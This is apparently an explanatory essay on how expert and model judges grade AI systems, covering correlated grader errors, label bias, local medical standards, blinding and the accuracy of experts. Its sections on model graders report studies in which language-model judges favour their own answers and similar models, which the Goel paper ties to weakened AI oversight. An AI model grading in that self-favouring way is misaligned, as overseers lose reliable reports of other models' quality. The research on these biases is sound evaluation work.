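Still, bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them without any review. The agents could also consult AI reviewers, and the built-in one never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. Its final reviews raised many of the same faults as the human judges, such as hand-picked examples. This support is limited, because Kirgis and colleagues concede that an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same record. The built-in reviewer was also milder than the humans, usually giving a "weak reject", and a separate reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

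The scores were so low that some unfairness in the grading would not have changed the verdict. A borderline score from the same judges would be very hard to interpret, because they had no human attempt at the same question to grade alongside the agent's.

Kirgis and colleagues did not use ordinary blind review because conference reviewers are independent but unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. As a compromise, outside specialists in the same narrow field could read the agent's paper and a human one without knowing which is which. Kirgis and colleagues have released the materials for one of the two questions and invited other experts to judge them.

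### How many judges is a panel worth?

Evaluators use several judges so that individual errors will cancel out. Errors that the judges share don't cancel, and a standard piece of statistics shows how much this reduces the value of a panel. Suppose that n judges score the same answers, that their errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The error variance of the panel's average score is then the variance for a single judge multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. A panel of m fully independent judges would have the single-judge variance divided by m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

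effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight judges count as eight when r = 0, but as only 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, when r = 0.3. Adding more judges of the same kind helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At r = 0.3, a hundred judges count as about 3.3.

The r in the formula is the correlation between judges' errors. Agreement between their verdicts can't replace it, because two excellent judges agree often when both are usually right. The kappa of about 0.18 for MYCIN's meningitis panel therefore can't be used as r, and calculating r requires knowing which verdicts were correct. Even a correct r misses any error that is the same on every case, such as leniency shared by the whole panel, because a correlation measures only how errors vary together. Shared errors also mislead statistical methods that try to infer the truth from verdicts alone.

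### Model graders that make the same mistakes

Evaluators often use language models as judges because specialists are slow and expensive. An evaluator can assemble a panel of eight models in an afternoon, and would naturally pick models from different companies to keep their judgments independent. Two papers from 2025 tested whether different models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question with a known answer wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions (most of them with ten options), the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13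 per cent by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this overlap in errors may not come from a shared defect. One wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, so even unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers would. And if the answer key contains a mistake, two models that both give the right answer will be marked as making the same error, which would affect the most accurate models most.

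Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. They compared these ratings with ones they had made by hand, which let them measure the correlation of errors directly. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their regression gives a correlation of about 0.65. At that value, a panel of eight is worth about 1.4 independent judges, and no panel could be worth more than about 1.5. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because any mistake in a human rating counts as an error shared by all the models.

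Shared mistakes distort grades in a predictable way. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks other models' answers correct when they match its own. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, all among the grader's 80, so both are wrong on 20. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those, the grader scores the weaker model at 72. A stronger model answers 90 correctly, including all of the grader's 80, so both are wrong on ten. If they give the same wrong answer to six of those, the stronger model gets 86. The grades differ by 14 points, although the real gap is 30. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark the others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially its relatives, and underrated more accurate ones.

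Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested graders that read free-text answers. They put 8,707 difficult questions in 14 subjects to 39 models twice, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its answers resembled each grader's. Their measure of resemblance, which is related to kappa, subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Nine models then graded the open answers as right or wrong, using only their own knowledge.

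Every grader gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is harmless, because accurate models should score well and also tend to resemble accurate graders. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine graders and remained statistically significant for each. One Qwen grader passed 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41).

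Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. If this has continued, replacing a panel's graders with newer, more accurate ones may make the panel less independent.

### Model graders and their own answers

A model is least independent as a judge when it grades its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all the answers to each question from best to worst, with names removed and the order shuffled. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer really is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

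All eight ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published results. The last column gives the figures as reported, which were corrected for presentation order.

| Model | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the other seven gave them | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
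| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The last column can't be used to compare the models' bias fairly, because a model that the others already place highly has little room to place itself higher. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first almost every time, but the others placed them second on average, so its difference could hardly have been larger. Self-preference is still large enough to change a result. With all eight judges counted, GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fourth, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5, but the two swap places if each model's judgment of its own answers is left out.

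Blinding did not prevent this, and revealing the names on 200 of the questions slightly reduced the average difference, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the models were not simply rewarding their own name. They may favor their own style, or their grades may reflect the same beliefs as their answers, much as a source expert's do. A model that alone recommended the right treatment would also rank its own answer higher than the others did, and it would be correct. Ansari and colleagues can't yet distinguish this from bias because their check by blinded physicians is incomplete.

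Other results from 2026 are mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every grader of image-and-text tasks favoured its own output, though to very different degrees. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond on matters of child safety, found no strong tendency for graders to favour their own company's models. Its graders looked for failures, whereas the graders in Ansari and colleagues' study had to rank eight answers, many of them close in quality. Ranking without ties may leave more room for a grader's preferences.

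Excluding each model's verdicts on itself is easy, but it doesn't remove the preference for similar models that Goel and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure each grader's error separately for every model it grades. But evaluators who use model graders because nobody can supply the answers have no such questions in the field itself, so they must assume that errors measured on easier questions carry over to the harder ones.

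## How do prejudice and parochialism distort expert grades?

Even a judge with no ties to a system or its builders may be prejudiced or parochial. Evaluators can measure prejudice by changing only the label on an answer and comparing the grades. Parochialism is harder to measure because a judge who follows the customs of one hospital or country may be applying a rule that is correct there.

### Standards that no person meets

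One judge in MYCIN's second test doubted that the computer had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and added that you would have to see such a patient to judge. *The Problem of Evaluation* quotes the remark as an example of bias about the proper role of computers in medicine. The judge had a point, since a physician at the bedside notices things that nobody writes in the chart. But a human consultant advising from the same chart would not have seen the patient either, so the objection is prejudiced only if the judge would have excused the human. The human prescribers in the third MYCIN test had not seen the patients at the bedside either.

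In *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, Chandrasekaran (1983) warned against the "superhuman human" fallacy, his term for holding a machine to a standard that no person meets. An evaluator who uses a panel of specialists can do this by accident. Suppose three specialists are each right in 80 per cent of cases and make their errors independently. At least one of them will be right in 99.2 per cent of cases (1 − 0.2³). A program that is right in 85 per cent of cases beats each specialist, but an evaluator who reviews its failures will find that at least one specialist was right in nearly all of them. The program then seems worse than humans, although no single human did as well. The MYCIN team's 90 per cent target was a milder version of the same mistake.

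A sponsor may reasonably want a program to do better than a typical specialist, because a faulty rule repeats its error for every patient it applies to, while one physician's bad habit affects only that physician's patients. But it is a fallacy to call this higher standard "expert level" and report that the program failed to reach it.

Chandrasekaran also warned of bias in favour of computers. A judge who assumes that a program has calculated its answer may check it less carefully than a colleague's opinion. Later experiments have found bias both for and against computers.

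### What happens when only the label changes

*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024) summarises two of the best-known psychological findings. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after watching both make the same error. Logg and colleagues (2019) presented an algorithm's advice as an estimate based on the input of many people, and found that people preferred it to advice from one person.

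These results are compatible because the first concerns people who have just seen the algorithm fail, and the second concerns people choosing between a pooled estimate and a single opinion. Judges of an expert system are usually closer to the first situation, since they look for mistakes in its answers. If they react as Dietvorst's participants did, an early error could lower the grades for later cases. An evaluator can give each judge the cases in a different random order, so that at least the same cases aren't always marked down.

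Harasta and colleagues tested whether labelling a legal document as AI-generated changes the score it gets. Without using AI, they wrote two acknowledgements of debt, one brief and one more detailed, both valid under Czech law. In early 2024, 33 lawyers and 42 law students scored the documents from 1 to 5 for correctness. Each participant saw one document marked as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted, with the labels swapped between two groups.

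| Document | Correctness when labelled human | Correctness when labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Detailed | 4.87 | 4.44 |
| Both together | 4.69 | 4.21 |

Whether a document was labelled as human or AI made a difference of 0.48 points, about as much as the 0.43-point gap between the detailed document and the brief one. When the detailed document carried the human label, 26 of 39 participants scored it higher for correctness than the brief one, and none scored it lower. When it carried the AI label, only 7 of 36 scored it higher, and 9 scored it lower. Students seemed more affected by the label than practising lawyers, but that difference was not statistically significant.

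The design may have exaggerated the effect. Participants saw a document labelled "AI" next to one labelled "human" and scored each under its label, which encouraged them to look for differences. Judges who see a single labelled answer might react less to the label.

A label can also be legitimate evidence. A lawyer who knows that language models sometimes invent citations has good reason to check a document more closely when it is labeled AI-generated, and finding an invented citation justifies a lower grade. A judge who lowers the grade without finding a fault is relying on a prior belief about such systems. That may be sensible in everyday work when there is no time to check, but it is circular in a test meant to find out whether the belief is true of this system.

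### How large is the penalty?

Two experiments varied both the label and the real author, so their effects can be compared. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports average trust of 3.80 for health information labelled as coming from human professionals and 3.67 for information labelled as AI. The actual source had a larger effect in the opposite direction, with text from a language model averaging 3.85 and text from people 3.62. When both were labelled as human, the model's text led by 0.25 points. Truthful labels reduced that lead to 0.11 points.

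*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 500 participants who rated written advice. They rated advice labelled as human 3.91 for overall quality and advice labelled as AI 3.60, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they rated advice actually written by a model well above human advice on cognitive empathy (understanding another person's point of view), at 4.17 against 3.50.

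Other experiments found no overall penalty. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human byline, an AI byline or no byline. The byline had no reliable effect on their ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether they would recommend the story, though it did affect how long they thought the story had taken to write. People with a more positive attitude to AI were more willing to recommend stories with an AI byline. An average effect near zero can therefore hide biases for and against machines, and a panel drawn mainly from enthusiasts or sceptics could still produce a biased grade.

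The largest recent test on professionals also found no AI penalty. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code in late 2025. The researchers randomly varied the labels on each piece, which gave the author's rank (the most junior level or Principal) and whether the author had used AI. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. Competence ratings were 0.18 higher with the senior label than with the junior one. The engineers also rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label gave the junior rank.

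Familiarity with AI may explain the missing penalty. Almost 98 per cent of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues compare their result with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers 9 per cent less competent if they had used AI. Reviewers who had adopted AI tools themselves showed practically no difference in their ratings, so the penalty came entirely from those who had not. If familiarity is the cause, a similar panel may show less prejudice now than it would have in 2024.

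Researchers in the Microsoft study did not check whether each engineer had noticed the AI label. AI came up in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the label and in only 7 of 236 on code without it, so some engineers had noticed. If many others overlooked it, the experiment would have underestimated any penalty. The label also described a person who had used AI as a tool. Engineers may judge an expert system differently when it answers alone, with no human author to vouch for the work.

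The effect of rank matters for any test that mixes human answers with a system's. If judges know which prescription came from a professor and which from a student, they may favour the professor's, and the system's ranking will depend partly on whom it is compared with. Asking judges whether a name or title influenced them won't settle whether it did. In eye-tracking research that Butler and colleagues cite, every programmer looked at the author's picture during code review, but only 2 per cent reported doing so.

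Replacing human judges with language models doesn't avoid the problem. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and 13 AI models judged how faithfully passages reproduced a literary style. The stated author biased both groups. When the researchers labelled AI-written passages as human-written, the models chose them more often, 64.1 per cent of the time. Evaluators therefore have to hide the source from model graders as well.

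### Local facts and local habits

The two regional objections to MYCIN's first test concerned prescribing habits and drug resistance. A judge is right to reject a drug for a local patient if most local strains of the bacterium resist it, but has no good reason to reject it just because physicians at the judge's hospital learned from their teachers to prefer an equally good one.

A small calculation shows how far correct answers can differ between places. Suppose a narrow drug fails against a share r of local strains, and each failure does harm L. A broader drug always works but does harm c to every patient through its side effects. The expected harm is r × L for the narrow drug and c for the broad one, so the narrow drug is better when:

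r < c / L

If a failure is 20 times as harmful as the side effects, the threshold for using the broad drug is 5 per cent resistance. A hospital where 2 per cent of strains are resistant should use the narrow drug, and one where 15 per cent are resistant should use the broad one. A judge from either hospital who applied their own hospital's rule to a patient at the other would mark the correct prescription as an error.

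Adding judges from more hospitals doesn't fix this. A panel with five judges from each hospital would split evenly on every such case, and a panel with six from one and four from the other would apply the first hospital's rule everywhere. The case description has to include the local resistance rate, or at least the location. Judges can then grade the answer for that place and fairly mark down a system that ignores the information.

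A local standard is legitimate when the judge can name a fact about the patient's surroundings that changes the right answer, such as resistance rates, the drugs that pharmacies stock, or the number to call for an ambulance. "We don't do it that way here" is not enough without a further reason. But some customs have a good reason that nobody remembers, so a judge who can't explain a rule may still be right to follow it. An evaluator should therefore investigate an unexplained local objection before discarding it.

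Some disagreements between experts may depend on profession rather than place. *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* describes a blinded comparison of medical reports that people and a language model had rewritten in plain language. On a scale from 4 to 20, a sports scientist gave the model's versions 17.9 and the human ones 16.8, a significant difference. A geriatrician gave them 13.9 and 14.5, a difference that was not significant. With only one judge from each field, we can't tell whether the professions disagree or only these two people do. But a study that used only the sports scientist would have reached a different conclusion from one that used only the geriatrician.

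### HealthBench and the wider panel

OpenAI's HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the largest attempt so far to grade medical advice by the standards of physicians from many places. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the grading criteria. Each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations has its own criteria, such as whether the response tells the user to seek emergency care. Meeting a criterion adds points if it describes desirable content and subtracts them if it describes an error. An automated grader decides which criteria a response meets, adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total. If the positive criteria are worth 20 points, a response that earns 15 of them but loses 6 for a dangerous error scores 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent.

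The physicians often disagreed about whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that Arora and colleagues put agreement at 55 to 75 per cent, both between physicians and between physicians and the automated grader. The paper's own analysis of 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians found that they agreed on 77.5 per cent of cases. Arora and colleagues' range is probably lower because it gives extra weight to the less common verdict, "not met".

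Physicians found the criterion met in 77 per cent of verdicts, so two judges who approved at that rate by chance would agree about 65 per cent of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). Nearly all cases had exactly two judges, which makes it possible to estimate kappa from the published figures:

kappa ≈ (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

This is about twice the value for MYCIN's meningitis panel. HealthBench's judges had an easier task, since each decided whether a response met one stated criterion rather than whether a whole treatment was acceptable.

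Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the disagreement. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians were generally harsh or lenient. Parochialism could still have affected the verdicts, because a physician who objects only when a response departs from local practice may have an ordinary approval rate overall. Those objections would fall into the 81.8 per cent of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explained. None of the analyses compared physicians by country, so the effect of nationality remains unknown.

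The clearest cause of disagreement in the study was missing information. Judges disagreed on 28 per cent of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on 13 per cent of cases with no such uncertainty. Medical uncertainty, where the science leaves the answer open, made no difference. These results suggest that evaluators can reduce some disagreement by describing cases more fully. The improvement would be limited, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether judges agreed.

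Later criticism of HealthBench is mostly that a panel from 60 countries did not produce criteria that fit each country. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical test, notes that HealthBench's criteria were written in English and cover no guidelines specific to China. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) gives Japanese examples. A criterion might require a response to give an American or Russian hotline number to a user with suicidal thoughts. Another rewards advice to treat psoriasis with clobetasol, a strong steroid, without supervision. That advice would be dangerous in Japan, where the drug requires a prescription.

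In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) measured how much such mismatches change the grades. Japanese physicians adapted the criteria for 79 HealthBench consultations, starting from drafts by a language model. The adapted criteria used Japanese ambulance numbers, and Japanese blood-pressure guidelines instead of American ones. Some criteria also needed new logic. In a case about cough syrup, for example, substituting only the name of the Japanese product would have penalised a true statement about its ingredients, because the formula differs.

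The researchers then graded responses from 18 language models by the adapted criteria and by a plain machine translation of the originals. Where a criterion's text had changed, the verdict flipped in 17.7 per cent of cases. Regrading with the same criteria flipped 7.3 per cent of verdicts, so noise in the automated grader explains some of the flips but not most of them. Some of the rest may come from clearer wording rather than local medicine, since the physicians also repaired faults in the original criteria.

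The ranking of the models changed much less. Hisada and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.817, where 1 means that two rankings are identical. For 18 models, this means that about 14 of the 153 pairs changed order, if there were no ties. A foreign standard can leave a ranking largely intact if it affects all the models' scores alike, for instance because none of them gets credit for giving the right Japanese telephone number. The translated test would therefore be adequate in most cases for choosing between models, but not for deciding whether one model's advice is safe for Japanese patients.

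According to Borgohain and Mariathas, Mutisya and colleagues (2025) have suggested grading by published clinical guidelines instead of individual physicians' opinions, and recording which version applies. This would make the standard easier to inspect and update, but not universal, since American and Japanese blood-pressure guidelines differ. HealthBench's partial remedy is a subset graded by 34 criteria that several physicians validated, for critical matters such as emergency referrals. Judges from different countries can agree that a patient with chest pain needs an ambulance, but a criterion they all accept cannot specify which number to call, because emergency numbers differ between countries.

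### How blinding works

Before removing names to blind the judges, the evaluator needs human answers to the same questions, written from the same information the system received. Without them, the judges know that every answer came from the machine, even with the names removed.

An editor then puts all the answers into a common format. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a study of psychological advice, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) removed bullet points and other typical signs of AI writing from GPT-4's replies. For medical answers, the editor might also replace regional brand names with generic ones, so that judges don't recognise an answer as foreign. Every edit risks changing the content, so someone other than the editor should compare the edited answers with the originals.

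Next, the evaluator gives each answer a code and shuffles the order for each judge. Judges must not receive their own work, because they would recognise it. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* assigned patients' records at random to three clinicians, excluding any who had written the record or its summary. The clinicians also received the full record so they could check each summary for accuracy.

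After grading, each judge should guess who or what wrote each answer. A judge who guesses first will have a source in mind while grading. The evaluator matches the codes to the authors only after the judges have guessed. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked.

Blind grading takes time and money. In the study of summaries, each clinician rated 30 by AI and 30 by people, twice as many as a test of the AI alone would have required. Giving all the work the same format also removes qualities that users may value, such as a clear layout. And some aspects of a system can't be graded blind. Chandrasekaran wanted evaluators to examine a program's intermediate conclusions and the structure of its reasoning as well as its final diagnosis, partly to predict how well it would work in a larger field. But any judge who saw a printout of several hundred rules firing in sequence would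 know that a computer produced it.

### When judges guess the source

Readers can recognise a language model's writing by its style, even after editing. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three experienced liver surgeons read anonymised articles by ten AI text generators and four surgeons in training. They identified the type of author correctly 78.57 per cent of the time. A judge who labelled every article as AI would have been right about 71 per cent of the time, because ten of the fourteen writers were machines, so the surgeons' accuracy overstates how badly blinding failed.

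All the references in the human articles appeared in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, compared with 46 per cent of those in the AI articles. A judge who looked up the references in an AI article would have learned that an AI probably wrote it, and would also have found a real fault in it. Deleting the references would have preserved the blinding but hidden the fault.

Partial leaks do less damage than the raw figures suggest. Suppose judges take b points off any answer they believe came from a machine. What matters is how much more often they suspect the machine's answers than the human ones:

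unfair loss to the machine = b × (share of machine answers taken for a machine's − share of human answers taken for a machine's)

Kaur and colleagues, whose work appears in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, asked 49 health professionals to identify the source of 20 replies to patients. The professionals attributed GPT-3.5's replies to a machine 73 per cent of the time and doctors' replies 50 per cent of the time, a difference of 23 percentage points. If b were 0.48 points, as among the lawyers and law students, the machine would unfairly lose about 0.11 points (0.23 × 0.48) relative to the doctors. This assumes that a private suspicion lowers a grade as much as an explicit label does.

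An evaluator's guess about who wrote an answer can also distort the grade. Franke Föyen and colleagues had 43 Swedish mental health clinicians rate replies to readers' letters, some written by a newspaper's experts and some by GPT-4. The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Yet for scientific quality they gave 3.75 out of 5 to replies they believed were by experts and 2.93 to those they believed were by AI. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards human expertise.

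Believing that a machine wrote a reply may have led clinicians to grade it lower, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. Clinicians may instead have guessed that a machine wrote a reply because they thought it was poor. This would still show that clinicians associate poor advice with AI, but not that the association lowered their grades. Either way, the guesses were unrelated to the real author, so any penalty affected GPT-4's and the experts' replies about equally. GPT-4's replies scored slightly higher for scientific quality than the experts' replies (3.46 against 3.21), although the difference was not significant.

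A judge who doesn't know that local bacteria resist a drug will approve an answer recommending it, even when blinded to the answer's source. To look for parochialism, evaluators can have separate local and outside panels grade the same blinded answers. *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma* describes a small pilot study that used specialists from inside and outside the institution. The outside readers found a significant difference between human and AI reports in the overall impression section. With so few reports, this could be due to chance. In a larger study, a consistent gap between the panels would show that the judges' workplace affects their grades. Evaluators would then need other evidence, such as laboratory data on resistance, to learn whether the local judges knew something the outsiders didn't.

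## What does a grade mean when the task is beyond the experts?

Even independent, blinded judges from many countries can be wrong when the task is too hard for them. Their grades may still be useful, since people can often recognise a right answer they could not have found themselves. How useful a grade is depends on what kind of difficulty the judge faces.

### Kinds of difficulty

Sometimes people cannot produce an answer but can check it without help. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, cite a creativity test that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. Similarly, chess players who could never have found a move by Fischer or Kasparov can see that it was sound once someone explains it. Mathematicians can also check a solution to a problem they have not solved if the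 solver supplies a proof that a computer can check, as with some of the solutions listed by the research organisation Epoch AI (2026).

People can often check one property of an answer but not its overall quality. Rushby describes AALPS, a program that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily tell whether a plan was the best possible, but another program could calculate the aircraft's centre of gravity at every stage of a parachute drop and check that it stayed within safe limits. A plan that passed was safe in that respect, but it might still have used the aircraft inefficiently.

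In other tasks, people can check an answer only with help. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* is a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that specialists wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch's human reviewers still had to go through the flags, but the mathematicians who first vetted the problems without AI help had missed the errors.

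Some answers can be checked only by waiting to see what happens. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports on forecasters who estimated, in 1988 and 1997, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of those answers came in 2022. Some questions about nuclear war cover a hundred years, so nobody can finish grading them before 2097. A judge who grades such a forecast today can assess its reasoning but not its accuracy.

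Waiting doesn't always show whether a forecast was right. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has reviewed old long-range forecasts, notes that the information needed to check one may be secret, untrustworthy or missing, for instance because a government agency has stopped measuring the variable. The question may also be too vague. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they did not define exactly what would count as a formally declared nuclear power.

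Finally, there are answers that nobody knows how to check. Kahneman and Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can know how. A historian could reject an account that got the facts of 1914 wrong. But if two accounts both fit the known facts, no evidence could show which was right.

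A single piece of advice can raise several of these difficulties. Suppose a system advises a physician about a cancer patient. The physician can check the arithmetic behind a dose, may need a second program to confirm what the system found in a scan, and will have to wait two years to learn whether the prognosis was right. Nobody will learn whether this patient would have done better on another drug, though a trial could show which drug is better on average. A single grade for the advice would combine some judgments that are much more reliable than others.

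### Which experts are accurate?

Psychologists long disagreed about whether experts are any good. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) attributed much of the disagreement to the fields they had studied. Researchers on decision making had found poor performance, mainly among people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had found skill in fields such as physics, where the object of study is stable.

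In Shanteau's review, as Kahneman and Klein summarize it, the professions with evidence of real expertise included livestock judges, soil judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

Kahneman, who had spent his career demonstrating errors of intuition, and Klein, who had spent his studying its successes, agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. An experienced fire commander can sense that a building is about to collapse because collapsing buildings give early signs and the commander has been to many fires. A trader has no comparable signs to learn from, since any public information that predicted a share's price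 would already have changed the price. A later review, Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, adds that feedback must be immediate and accurate.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a similar problem in finance. An expert predicts that a company will be in trouble within a year, so the bank withdraws its support and the company gets into trouble. If an evaluator then used the company as a test case, the outcome would seem to confirm the prediction.

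Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. An auditor's grades would then be good evidence about a system's advice on receivables but weak evidence about its advice on fraud, a difference an evaluator would miss by checking only whether the auditor is qualified.

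The judge's own confidence is no substitute for such an inquiry. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill. Colleagues' opinions are more useful, and researchers of Klein's school usually rely on them to identify experts. Colleagues can distinguish an outstanding fire commander from a mediocre one. But in a profession that gets no usable feedback, they may pick out only the most respected person in an inaccurate group.

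### Experts against formulas

The best evidence on how often experts fall short comes from comparing them with formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which people and statistical rules made the same predictions about health or behaviour. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, people did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent, and the two performed similarly in the rest.

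Inconsistency is part of the reason. In a 1970 study by Goldberg that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to sort patients into psychotic and neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and applied it to new cases, where it was almost always more accurate than the clinician. Rushby reports the same effect in the Oregon study of student grades, with a validity of 0.43 for formulas fitted to the judges' predictions and 0.37 for the judges themselves. The formulas used no information that the judges lacked, and were more accurate only because they treated the same evidence the same way every time. A judge who is inconsistent when making predictions will probably be inconsistent when grading them too.

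For politics, the standard evidence is Tetlock's study of about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, among them economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts. According to Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, they made some 28,000 predictions over many years. The average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. (The Journal of Accountancy gives 82,361 forecasts. This is probably the same material counted differently, because participants rated three possible outcomes for each event, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.)

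The average combines two groups of experts. Those who applied one big idea to everything did worse than chance, although they were unusually willing to call an event certain or impossible. Those who drew on many kinds of evidence and often said "maybe" did slightly better than chance. Qualifications did not distinguish the two groups, so a panel chosen for credentials and confidence could contain many of the worst forecasters.

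Tetlock and colleagues point out that the main results of Tetlock's original study did not extend beyond about five years, and that the study never showed experts to be no better than chance. Kahneman and Klein therefore went too far when they concluded from its results that long-term political forecasting is impossible. In a later analysis by Tetlock and colleagues, covering up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, the forecasters had little time, and "expert" meant little more than postgraduate training and a professional interest in the topic. Still, the result suggests that even within one field, evaluators have to ask which questions an expert can answer.

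### What an imperfect judge does to a score

In a simple case, we can calculate exactly how a judge's mistakes affect a system's score. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the system is right with probability a, the judge is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The judge marks the system's answer correct when it matches the judge's own.

The judge can give a mark in two situations. If both are right, which happens with probability aq, the mark is deserved. If both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − a)(1 − q), they must have chosen the same wrong answer, because there is only one. The system then gets a mark for an error. Adding the two gives:

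measured score = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With a judge who is right 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8), the results are:

| System | True accuracy | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker system | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Stronger system | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Perfect system | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Copy of the judge, mistakes included | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The formula doesn't apply to the last row, because a copy's errors are not independent of the judge's.

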